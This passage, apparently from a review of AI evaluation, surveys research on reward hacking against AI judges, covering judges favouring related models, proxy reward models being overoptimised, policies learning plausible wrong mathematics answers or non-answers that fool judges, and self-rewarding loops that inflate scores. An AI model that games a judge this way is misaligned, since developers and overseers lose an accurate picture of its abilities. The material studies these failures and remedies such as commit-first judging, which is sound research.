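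With 100 questions, the margin of error on a human share near 50% is about ten points either way, so GPT-4o's excess could be chance. Judges also disagreed with the humans when neither student was their own. When GPT-4o's student was compared with LLaMA's, Gemini gave GPT-4o's student 14.2 points more than the humans did, so some of Gemini's 18.9 points may come from rating LLaMA's student lower than the humans did. The human labels therefore support a real home-field advantage for Gemini, leave GPT-4o's uncertain and show none for LLaMA.

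The rewriting experiment also counts against the benign explanation that a student won because its answers were more accurate or complete. If that were so, neutralising the style should have changed little. But good formatting can help a reader, so the student had deserved some of the points it lost in the rewriting.

Li and colleagues also looked for the effect on a public leaderboard. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 model judges, than on a leaderboard of human votes. The shift is small among 41 models, and three related models are too few to show that leakage caused it.

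### Correcting the judge

To test remedies, Li and colleagues collected pairs of answers that people had already compared. GPT-4 was the judge, and one answer in each pair came from a related student model, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. They measured error bias, which is the rate at which the judge wrongly picks the related student's answer minus the rate at which it wrongly picks the other answer. A judge that errs equally in both directions scores zero.

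| Method | Error bias |
|---|---|
| No correction | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the text | 18.7 |
| Subtracting one overall bias estimate | 20.7 |
| Subtracting a bias estimate from similar cases | 7.3 |

Only the last method, contextual calibration, helped much, and it needs a held-out set of similar cases to estimate the bias. Paraphrasing had no effect here, although neutralising style had halved the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini. Step-by-step reasoning helped a little, but Roytburg and colleagues found that it reduced self-preference in some models and increased it in others, including several Qwen models.

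It is also unclear how much of this error bias is leakage. The paper's main text describes pairs that contain a student's answer, but the appendix describes pairs in which GPT-4 wrote the other answer. If the appendix is correct, the test would largely measure GPT-4's preference for its own text over its student's.

The simpler remedy is to use different models for training and evaluation. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) does this for models that rank documents, training them on one judge's scores and testing them with a second judge. Under the second judge, a small ranking model scored 0.771 on NDCG, while the larger model that had supervised it scored 0.577. The paper suggests that the larger model had learned the first judge's quirks along with its useful signal. It also notes that Yi-1.5 and LLaMA-3 probably share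 training data, and therefore some social assumptions.

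## How the gap grows as training against an evaluator continues

Tracking how home-field advantage develops during training requires independent scores at many points in the same run, because comparing a system only before and after training against an evaluator doesn't show what happens in between. Collecting that many human scores is expensive, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters.

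### The gold reward model experiment

Gao and colleagues took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n reranking or by reinforcement learning, and scored the outputs with both the proxy, which served as the training evaluator, and the gold model, which served as the independent evaluator.

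The two scores rose together at first. Then the gold score peaked and fall began while the proxy score kept rising. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold. Among 100, it was a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold. Among 30,000, the top answer's gold score was back up to 0.55. Scores on single questions are erratic, and the clean rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

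To measure how much optimisation had taken place, they used the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. This is the average, over answers from the optimised policy, of

ln(probability under the optimised policy / probability under the original policy).

It is zero for an unchanged policy and grows as the policy favours answers that the original would rarely have given. For best-of-n reranking, a simple formula gives it directly: KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n. Sixteen candidates give a KL of 1.8, and 1,000 give 5.9. Because KL behaves like a squared distance, Gao and colleagues worked with its square root, d = √KL. Two formulas fitted the gold scores:

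Reranking: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Both scores start at zero for the original policy. The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. In the reranking formula, α is the initial gain per unit of distance, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to answers that no longer resemble the ones the proxy was trained on, for which its scores stop tracking quality. They attribute the difference between α and the proxy score's steeper slope to random error. In the earlier best-of-sixteen example, all the error was random, so true quality could never fall.

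### Where the gold score peaks

The paper plots its coefficients without listing them, so the numbers here are invented. For reranking, let α = 1 and β = 0.25. The gold score peaks where its slope is zero, at d = α/(2β) = 2, and its value there is α²/(4β) = 1. Suppose the proxy score rises by 1.5 per unit of distance. (Gao and colleagues found the rise only roughly linear.)

| Distance d | Candidates per question | Proxy score | Gold score | Home-field advantage |
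|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 147 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 4.5 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 6.0 | 0 | 6.00 |

Choosing from six candidates gives answers as good as choosing from 22,000, but the proxy scores the larger search three times as high. The advantage is already large when answer quality peaks, so stopping there would protect the system's quality, but its reported score would still be inaccurate.

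Under the reinforcement-learning formula, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β × d. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, it peaks at about 1.5 when d = 7.4 (a KL of about 55), and falls back to zero at d = 20. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than reranking for the same effect, so KL is not a valid measure of which of two methods has optimised harder. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores instead, the gold scores looked much more alike.

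The reranking formula, chosen using at most 1,000 candidates, also correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Developers often add a KL penalty to keep a policy near its starting point, but it only had the same effect as stopping earlier. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

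The formulas also fit results from outside the original experiment. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. The formula fit the results with half the error of a quadratic curve.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the largest achievable gain grows as

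√min(ln M, KL),

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model. Once KL passes roughly ln M, the comparisons contain no further information to select on, and more optimisation only risks exploiting the proxy. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score followed the square root of ln M closely, though for the smallest proxy plain ln M fitted almost as well. The growth is very slow under either rule. Collecting 500 times as many comparisons, the full range of the experiment, only doubles ln M, which raises the theoretical ceiling by something like 40%.

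A gold model standing in for people measures the gap between a proxy and its labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models' errors may be correlated, in which case a gold model would miss some of the advantage.

### What reward-model ensembles fixed

Combining several translation metrics left fewer errors to exploit, and combining reward models might do the same. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) by training five proxy reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores in three ways: the average, the lowest of the five, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. To imitate disagreement between human raters, they also ran the experiment with 25% of the labels flipped.

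When reranking used the reward models' lowest score or the disagreement penalty, the gold score did not decline even at 12,500 candidates. With the plain average, it did decline when the labels were noisy, because one badly mistaken model can still raise the average. Reinforcement learning also needed a small KL penalty to prevent the decline. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which lowered performance considerably.

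For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch, identical except for the random seed, and made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when one of them reranked a policy's outputs, reward models from a different pretraining run scored its choices significantly lower than reward models from the same run did. Two reward models with different fine-tuning seeds can therefore still lack independence, because both inherit errors from the same pretrained model.

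Ensembles drawn from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles from a single run, and both beat individual reward models. But neither kind of ensemble removed the errors that all its members shared. Summarisers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for quality wrote too much, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused a few stock formats. All the reward models had learned from the same preference data. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why shared errors remain. As an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it converges to the one favoured by its members' average reward, so it keeps any bias in that average.

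### Twelve policies and judges on school mathematics

When a prompted language model supplies the reward, there may be no early phase of real improvement. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. Before reinforcement learning, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems with greedy decoding. The judge was always a separate, frozen model that saw the problem and a proposed solution but not the correct answer. It was asked whether the final answer was right, and the more strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No", the higher the reward.

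Wang trained 12 combinations of policy and judge, with two to four runs each. The table shows the results after 150 training steps. Home-field advantage is the rise in acceptance minus the change in accuracy, both measured as shares of the same held-out answers. AUC is the probability that the judge, before training, scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one (0.5 is chance).

| Judge | Policy size | Judge's initial AUC | Accepted by judge | Correct | Home-field advantage | Depth of exploitation |
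|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 0.47 to 0.58 | 0.33 to 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 0.66 to 0.78 | 0.61 to 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 0.57 to 0.91 | 0.33 to 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 0.60 to 0.88 | 0.33 to 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 0.59 to 0.94 | 0.33 to 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
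| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 0.69 to 0.90 | 0.61 to 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 0.60 to 0.91 | 0.33 to 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 0.62 to 1.00 | 0.33 to 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 0.68 to 1.00 | 0.33 to 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | not recorded | 0.61 to 0.47 | – | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 0.65 to 0.93 | 0.61 to 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
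| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.78 to 0.99 | 0.61 to 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.97 |

Acceptance rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it, and it rose on problems that the policy had never trained on. Accuracy, averaged over each combination's runs, never rose by more than 0.04. In a sample of 220 accepted answers that were wrong according to the answer key, nearly all were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake rather than bizarre tricks. The mistake was most often a wrong plan for the problem and sometimes an arithmetic slip.

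Accuracy might have stayed flat because 150 steps were too few for such small models to learn anything, rather than because of the judge. To check, Wang repeated the training with rewards based on the correct answers. The 1.5B policy's accuracy rose by 0.054 on 500 held-out problems (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), so the judges' rewards failed to produce an improvement that correct rewards could. The 0.5B policy gained only 0.022, with an interval that includes zero, so its lack of progress may have had little to do with the judges. They still seem to have harmed it somewhat, since its accuracy fell to 0.02 with the weakest OLMo-2 judge but stayed near its starting level with correct rewards.

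Rising accuracy on the answers sampled during training can easily be mistaken for learning. With the 3B Qwen judge, the accuracy of the 1.5B policy's samples rose from 0.51 to a peak of 0.74, while its accuracy under greedy decoding barely changed. During training, the policy draws each token at random, and early on this often leads it away from the solution to which it assigns the highest probability. Training concentrated the samples on that solution, which greedy decoding already produced. The same thing happened with correct rewards, so the rise isn't a sign of exploitation.

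### The judge's ability or the capability gap?

For each combination, Wang set an acceptance threshold that 80% of the correct answers passed before training, then tracked the share of wrong answers that passed it. The depth of exploitation is the rise in this false-positive rate, averaged over steps 101 to 150, divided by the largest possible rise, which is from the starting rate to 1. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose from 0.28 to 0.76, so the depth is 0.48/0.72 = 0.67.

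Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start of training were exploited less deeply by the end. The rank correlation between starting AUC and depth of exploitation is −0.69 (interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, the larger judge was also exploited less, but size did not reliably predict depth across families. Among judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the final depth was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2. Both policies were Qwen models, so sharing a family with the policy did not make a judge easier to fool here.

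A rival account holds that what matters is how capable the judge is relative to the policy. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) model weaker AI systems overseeing a stronger one as a game whose outcome depends on the difference in ability. At a difference of 400 points on a chess-style rating scale, they estimate that oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in debates but only 9% to 14% in three other games.

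Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, also argue that exploitation gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as its judge. Here the curve had the shape that Gao and colleagues found. Accuracy peaked at about 73%, compared with 77% for training on correct answers, then fell while the reward kept rising. When they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fifty words, exploitation came faster. (Training the policy to act as a critic of its own solutions as well raised the peak to about 75% and largely prevented the fall. But they had to limit the critic's length, because long critiques fooled the judge too.)

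The faster exploitation fits both accounts, however. Weakening a judge makes it worse at telling right from wrong, and it also widens its deficit relative to the policy. Separating the two explanations requires judges of different ability with similar gaps to their policies, which is why Wang crossed two policies with several judges. Wang measured the gap as

ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)) − ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)),

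with the judge's AUC and the policy's accuracy before training. A larger value means a bigger lead for the judge, which on the gap account should delay exploitation.

Two comparisons that Wang had specified in advance came out opposite to what the gap account predicts. The 3B Qwen judge led the 0.5B policy by 2.40, while the 7B judge led the 1.5B policy by only 1.49. Yet the 3B judge reached a depth of 0.5 after about 26 steps, and the 7B judge took about 90. The other comparison, between the 1.5B and 3B judges, came out the same way, at 19 steps against 37. The policy-size result of Gao and colleagues also points away from the gap account, since a more capable policy did not exploit the same reward model any further.

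This evidence doesn't settle which of the two explanations is right, because they use nearly the same numbers across the 12 combinations. With only two policies, the gap is a transformed AUC minus one of two constants. Depth has a correlation of −0.69 with AUC and −0.30 with the gap, but the interval for the difference runs from −0.95 to 0.00. For the speed of exploitation, neither correlation is clearly different from zero. Wang points out that even these intervals are too narrow, because the combinations share judges and policies and are therefore not 12 independent observations.

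The design also barely tests the case that the gap account mostly concerns, a judge weaker than the policy. In 11 combinations the judge was at least as large as the policy. The exception was Qwen3 0.6B, which has less than half the parameters of the policy it judged but solved about as many problems (58.5% against 61%). The policy fooled Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen2.5 1.5B almost completely and about equally quickly, so the comparison could have shown little extra effect from a gap. A decisive test would need more policies, including some much stronger than their judges.

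### Predicting which errors a policy will exploit

Even a reliable link between AUC and depth would not tell a developer which of a judge's errors to repair. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict this before training starts. They studied 14 known kinds of non-answer that some judges accept as correct, such as stray symbols and bare claims of correctness. Their argument is that reinforcement learning can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge then rewards it. They call the product of these two rates the pattern's exposure:

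exposure = (how often the policy produces the pattern) × (how often the judge accepts it).

Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per training step. A pattern that appears in 2% of the answers and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 0.5% of the answers and fools the judge 90% of the time earns about 1.2. The policy should therefore exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

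On its own, Lyu and colleagues' 1.5B policy almost never produced any of the patterns (19 times in 174,760 answers), and it exploited nothing in 300 steps. They therefore fine-tuned it briefly on data containing the patterns at rates of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0%, rotating the rates so that each pattern appeared at every rate. They then ran 36 training runs against seven judges, which in this study saw the reference answer.

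The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of those runs and the highest production rate in only two. Six further runs had just two planted patterns, chosen so that either false-positive rate or production rate would predict the wrong one. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in all six. It also did so in three of four runs where a rule blocked one pattern.

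Exposure also predicted fairly well when a pattern would take hold. In the 36 main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 rewards per step took hold. Each pattern that did take hold had first received between 234 and 804 rewards, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the time this took.

All the exploitation occurred on problems that the policy could rarely solve. Lyu and colleagues trained it with GRPO, which scores each response relative to others on the same problem, so an accepted non-answer stands out more when most honest attempts fail. They calculate that GRPO pushed the policy about 2.6 times as hard on difficult problems as on easy ones.

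These results complicate the link Wang reports between a judge's initial ability and the depth of exploitation. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge with a version of it that other researchers had fine-tuned to check answers. The fine-tuned version was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, at 97.9% against 93.3%, yet the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and the original in only one. The two studies are compatible. Wang's policies exploited ordinary wrong solutions, which an accuracy test on ordinary answers covers, but non-answers are too rare in such a test to affect the score. Wang also limits the AUC finding to judges without special training. Even a newer and larger judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted one meaningless string as the correct answer to 84.7% of the problems.

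The method predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, another pattern, which the judge accepted more often, later overtook the first because the policy's behavior had changed since the original measurement. The method also requires a list of patterns to look for, and a larger policy may find some that nobody has listed.

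## A model that judges its own mathematics answers

In self-rewarding training, a language model grades its own answers and then learns to write more like the ones it graded highly. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* to get past two limits of ordinary preference training: human raters may be less capable than the model, and a frozen reward model can't improve. But it also makes the training evaluator and the system it grades the same model. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how this affects scores on school mathematics, where an answer key shows which answers are correct.

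### The loop and the hidden answer key

Zhou's main experiment used Qwen3-4B and GSM8K, the problems on which Wang trained policies against frozen judges. Each iteration has four steps:

1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 training questions, with a short explanation for each.
2. The same model, prompted as a strict grader, scores every answer from 0 to 1. It sees the question and the answer but no reference solution.
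3. Where one answer to a question scored at least 0.5 and another scored less, the two form a pair, with the accepted answer marked as better.
4. Training with DPO shifts the model towards the accepted answers and away from the rejected ones.

The audit uses GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. The model answers them, the judge passes or fails each answer, and a program separately compares the final number with the answer key. The key never enters a prompt or influences the training pairs, so the loop can't optimise against it.

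Over three runs, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed near 0.20. The home-field advantage is therefore the whole rise, about 0.22. The final gap between pass rate and accuracy is 0.74, but 0.52 of it existed before training because the judge already passed most wrong answers.

As a control, Zhou ran the loop with the answer key in place of the judge. Accuracy rose by 0.03, and Zhou concludes that the inflation comes from optimising against the judge and not from DPO itself. But as with Wang's smaller policy, the model learned little even with correct rewards, so the flat accuracy under the judge is weak evidence that the judge's verdicts limited learning. The stronger finding is that those verdicts indicated a large improvement when there was almost none.

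In one example from Wang's experiments, a judge with 7 billion parameters accepted a wrong answer to an addition problem. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. Only the last sum is wrong, so a judge that responds to how plausible a solution looks has little reason to reject it.

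### How large the gap can get

Let a be the model's accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate and m the share of correct answers that the judge wrongly rejects. The judge passes a × (1 − m) of all answers because they are right and it recognises them, and (1 − a) × f because they are wrong and it misses the error. Subtracting the accuracy from this total gives

gap = (1 − a) × f − a × m.

The gap is largest when the judge accepts every answer (f = 1 and m = 0), so it cannot exceed 1 − a. At an accuracy of 0.20 the limit is 0.80, and Zhou's model came close with a gap of 0.74. By the same formula, a gap of that size requires the judge to accept at least 0.74/0.80, or about 92%, of the wrong answers. Before training, the gap required it to accept at least 65%.

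A model that is right 95% of the time can have a gap of at most 0.05, however gullible its judge. The danger is greatest on tasks that the model mostly fails, which are also the tasks where developers most want it to improve. Zhou repeated the loop with four sizes of Qwen3, each judging itself, and audited them on 128 questions:

| Model | Pass rate after training | Accuracy after training | Gap | Largest possible gap |
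|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.794 | 0.159 | 0.635 | 0.841 |
| 4B | 0.909 | 0.299 | 0.609 | 0.701 |
| 8B | 0.951 | 0.331 | 0.620 | 0.669 |
| 14B | 0.922 | 0.391 | 0.531 | 0.609 |

The larger models had smaller gaps mainly because they had fewer wrong answers to accept. As a share of the ceiling, the gap was smallest for the 1.7B model.

### Other judges accept the same errors

Zhou then had models that took no part in the training judge the 4B policy's wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48% of the wrong answers at the start and 57% after training, and Gemma-3-12B's acceptance rate rose from 76% to 92%. Qwen3-14B, which is from the policy's own family but 3.5 times its size, accepted 77% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Training evidently made the wrong answers more convincing in general, not just to the judge that rewarded them.

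This would mislead a developer who used one of these models as the independent evaluator. With accuracy at 0.20, a rise of 0.16 in Gemma's false-positive rate adds about 0.13 to its pass rate, if it still passes correct answers at the same rate. The measured home-field advantage would then be about 0.09 instead of 0.22, and the developer would count more than half of the inflation as confirmed progress.

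A panel of judges from three model families did little better. Zhou combined the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges under the strictest rule, which accepts an answer only if all three do. The panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run and an average of 65% over three runs. Llama, the strictest of the three judges, accepted 57% on its own.

Correlated errors only partly explain why the panel accepted wrong answers. If the three judges had erred independently, the panel would still have accepted about 47% of them (0.9 × 0.92 × 0.57). Requiring unanimity gives little protection once training has raised every judge's error rate, whereas three independent judges that each accept 10% of wrong answers would jointly accept only one in a thousand.

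Zhou proves why the rates rise together. Suppose each judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks. Optimising an answer for plausibility then makes every judge more likely to accept it, so it is also more likely to pass under any voting rule in which an extra vote in favour never hurts. If three independent judges each accept an answer with a probability of 0.5, all three accept it 12.5% of the time. If each accepts it with a probability of 0.95, all three do so 86% of the time. Adding judges slows the rise but doesn't stop it, as long as plausibility sways them all.

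Training against the panel rewarded the policy for satisfying all three judges. The share of its wrong answers that passed the panel rose from 41.2% to 73.3%, with no change in accuracy. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. Using only a judge from another model family didn't solve the problem either, since a Qwen policy trained against a Llama judge ended with a gap of 0.40.

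Shared errors matter more when the judges are individually stricter. Three judges accepted 44.5%, 60.0% and 25.7% of the wrong computer programs written by Qwen3-1.7B before any training. If their errors had been independent, all three would have accepted about 7% of the programs, but they accepted 16.4%. Even without any optimisation, a panel can do little better than its best judge, or worse. In Kohli's tests on sentence pairs, a majority vote of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time on one dataset, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On another dataset, the panel was right 77.7% of the time and the best judge 84.2%.

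### Making the judge answer first

In an audit of 128 questions, Zhou's judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers even when instructed to solve each problem itself and reject the answer when in doubt. The judge could see the candidate's solution while it worked, and apparently followed it.

The repair that worked requires the judge to write its own answer in a fixed form before comparing it with the candidate's, and to accept the candidate if the two match. This cut the false-positive rate from 0.719 to 0.012, even though the candidate stayed visible throughout. Hiding the candidate until the judge had finished its own answer also worked. With the candidate hidden, the false-positive rate on the full test set was 0.012 for answers from the start of the loop and 0.010 for those from the later iteration, and the judge accepted 97% of correct answers.

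The model solved 93% of the problems as the judge but only about 20% as the policy. Most of the difference seems to come from requiring the policy to answer in a terse format with its reasoning mode off. Some of the repair's benefit may also come from giving the judge more room to think. In a repeat with a Gemma policy, the judge that solved the problems first had its reasoning mode on and a limit of 2,048 tokens, compared with 256 for the ordinary judge.

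Zhou also used the repaired judge as the training evaluator. Across three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, whereas the ordinary judge's false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89 on the same questions. The repair stopped the score from inflating, but the model's accuracy stayed flat with both judges.

### The limit set by the judge's own errors

A judge that commits to an answer accepts a wrong candidate only if its own answer is the same wrong answer. It must therefore have failed the problem itself. If it solves a share c of the questions, and the candidate doesn't influence its answer, then

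false-positive rate ≤ 1 − c.

With c = 0.93, the limit is 0.07. A strict calculation would measure c on the questions the policy got wrong, which are likely to be harder. The rate of 0.719 under the first repair is about ten times the limit, so Zhou infers that the judge was relying on the candidate instead of solving the problem independently.

The actual rate is usually lower than the limit, because two wrong answers often differ. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, work this out for questions with k possible answers. If the judge's mistakes fall evenly on the k − 1 wrong ones, it accepts

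- a correct answer with probability c, and
- a wrong answer with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1).

A judge that solves 70% of four-option questions would accept 70% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. At c = 1/k, or 25% here, it would accept correct and wrong answers equally often, so its verdicts would carry no information. If the judge shared wrong answers at the 60% rate that Kim and colleagues measured, it would accept at least 18% of the wrong answers instead of 10%, assuming that it fails as often on these questions as on the rest.

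With free-form answers, two independent mistakes rarely produce the same answer, so even a weak judge rarely accepts a wrong one. But a judge that solves 30% of the problems rejects about 70% of the correct solutions, and a stronger model would learn the most from those.

The repair therefore doesn't work for tasks that the judge can't solve, including any where a weaker model has to supervise a stronger one. It also doesn't work for essays, research plans or most proofs, because two good answers may not match. Zhou suggests having the judge commit to a rubric or a set of runnable tests instead, but leaves this for future work. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic, so their judge only has to weigh the critic's objections and doesn't need to commit to an answer. When they weakened the judge further, they made up for it by adding a round in which the policy could answer the critic.

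### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Zhou tested the limit on 120 recent programming problems. For each problem, judges chose the best of 16 programs written by Qwen3-1.7B, and Zhou ran the chosen programs on hidden tests. Committing first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8B judge, but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7B judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong.

The same thing can happen with much stronger models. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, had Claude Sonnet 5 write 96 programs for each of four small tasks, in rounds of eight. After each round, the two best programs seeded the next round. Half of a program's score came from tests available to the search and half from Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. Gozel then counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed a set of hidden tests.

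One task was to merge overlapping intervals of numbers. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs were wrong but scored well. The winning program merged intervals that didn't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The judge identified the faulty line, described what it did and counted it as a reason for a perfect score. When the judge committed to its own program before grading, no wrong programs scored well in either run.

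On a second task, reading durations from text, committing first made matters worse, and the count rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own program accepted badly formed durations, so candidates with the same fault matched it. In one run, the candidates' final score on the hidden tests was 0.667, the same as the judge's own program.

Gozel recommends checking beforehand whether the judge can solve the task. This check took twelve calls per judge and cost pennies. Opus 4.8 solved the duration task in none of three attempts and the interval task in one of three. Because the judge commits to a single solution for the whole run, its success on the interval task may have depended partly on luck. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model, solved the interval task in all three attempts and was the better judge of it, letting only 4 faulty programs through as an ordinary judge.

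This fix is not yet common practice. Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, examined 24 default judge configurations from eight widely used software frameworks. None made the judge commit to its own answer before seeing the candidate answer. Nine told the judge to work through the problem with the candidate answer in view, the same instruction that left the false-positive rate at 0.719 in Zhou's results.

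### How far the result extends

The rise from 0.72 to 0.94 comes from a small model that had to answer without its usual reasoning. When Zhou allowed written reasoning in mathematics, the gap was only about 0.09 to 0.13. The bound explains part of the difference, because reasoning raises accuracy and leaves fewer wrong answers to accept. Current models normally reason before they answer, so the main figures overstate what to expect from them on school mathematics.

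Gaps are larger again on harder tasks. In the programming experiment, Qwen3-1.7B reasoned at length, yet the gap grew from 0.20 with a single program to 0.588 when the same model chose the best of 16. The chosen programs passed 29% of the time, compared with an average of 27%. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, Ministral-3-8B chose among 16 of its own answers and had a gap of 0.348. Many of its answers were cut off or unreadable, but when only clean answers were counted, the gap with a single answer was still 0.143.

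Zhou found no gap on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The judge could still be unreliable there, because wrong answers it accepts and right answers it rejects cancel out in the gap. For example, a judge that accepts 40% of wrong answers and rejects 40% of right ones has a gap of zero when half the answers are correct.

The loop also doesn't inflate scores every time. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 0.16 to 0.21 in three of five runs and fell slightly in the other two. Accuracy hardly changed in any of the five. In the three runs where the pass rate rose, the answers also grew longer, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%.

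### Self-rewarding that improves models

Several studies report real gains from self-rewarding. Yuan and colleagues started with Llama 2 70B, had it write four answers to each new prompt and grade them out of five, and trained it with DPO to prefer the best to the worst. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of a conventionally fine-tuned version 62.5% of the time and preferred the other version's answers 9.8% of the time. GPT-4 did not grade answers during training, but its judgments don't establish that an answer is correct, and it may share the model's preferences much as Gemma shared Qwen's errors. The model did not improve in some areas, including mathematics and logical reasoning.

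In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) found improvement in mathematics and confirmed it with formal checks. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on the verdicts of a frozen copy of itself. In one task, the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target value. It learned to exploit three of the four judge prompts, but with the fourth, the most explicit, it gained about 20%, as much as with a formal checker. On problems from the MIT Integration Bee, a calculus contest, training on exercises it had written itself raised its score by 8 points to 43%.

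Both tasks are easier to check than to solve. A judge can check an arithmetic expression by evaluating it and a proposed integral by differentiating it, so it doesn't need to be able to solve the problem itself. This may also explain how GPT-4o, which scored 42% on the contest problems, could train a model that improved from 50% to 67%. Chen and colleagues exclude such cases from their model for the same reason.

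A judge can also do well without an easy check or a committed answer. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with a judge of about 26 billion parameters. They had adjusted the judge's scores on 1,024 labelled answers to match the real chance of being correct. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. It reached 76.9% with the answer key and barely rose with random rewards. They found no sign of exploitation in 100 training steps. This is evidence against a strong reading of Zhou, that every judge that scores a visible answer is unsafe to train on, although Agnihotri and Kapoor were testing their own company's product. The model also started out mostly right, so the judge's average score could not have exceeded the model's accuracy by more than 0.28. When they trained only on problems that the model mostly failed, the judge became overconfident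 and gave answers an average 28% chance of being correct when 17% were.

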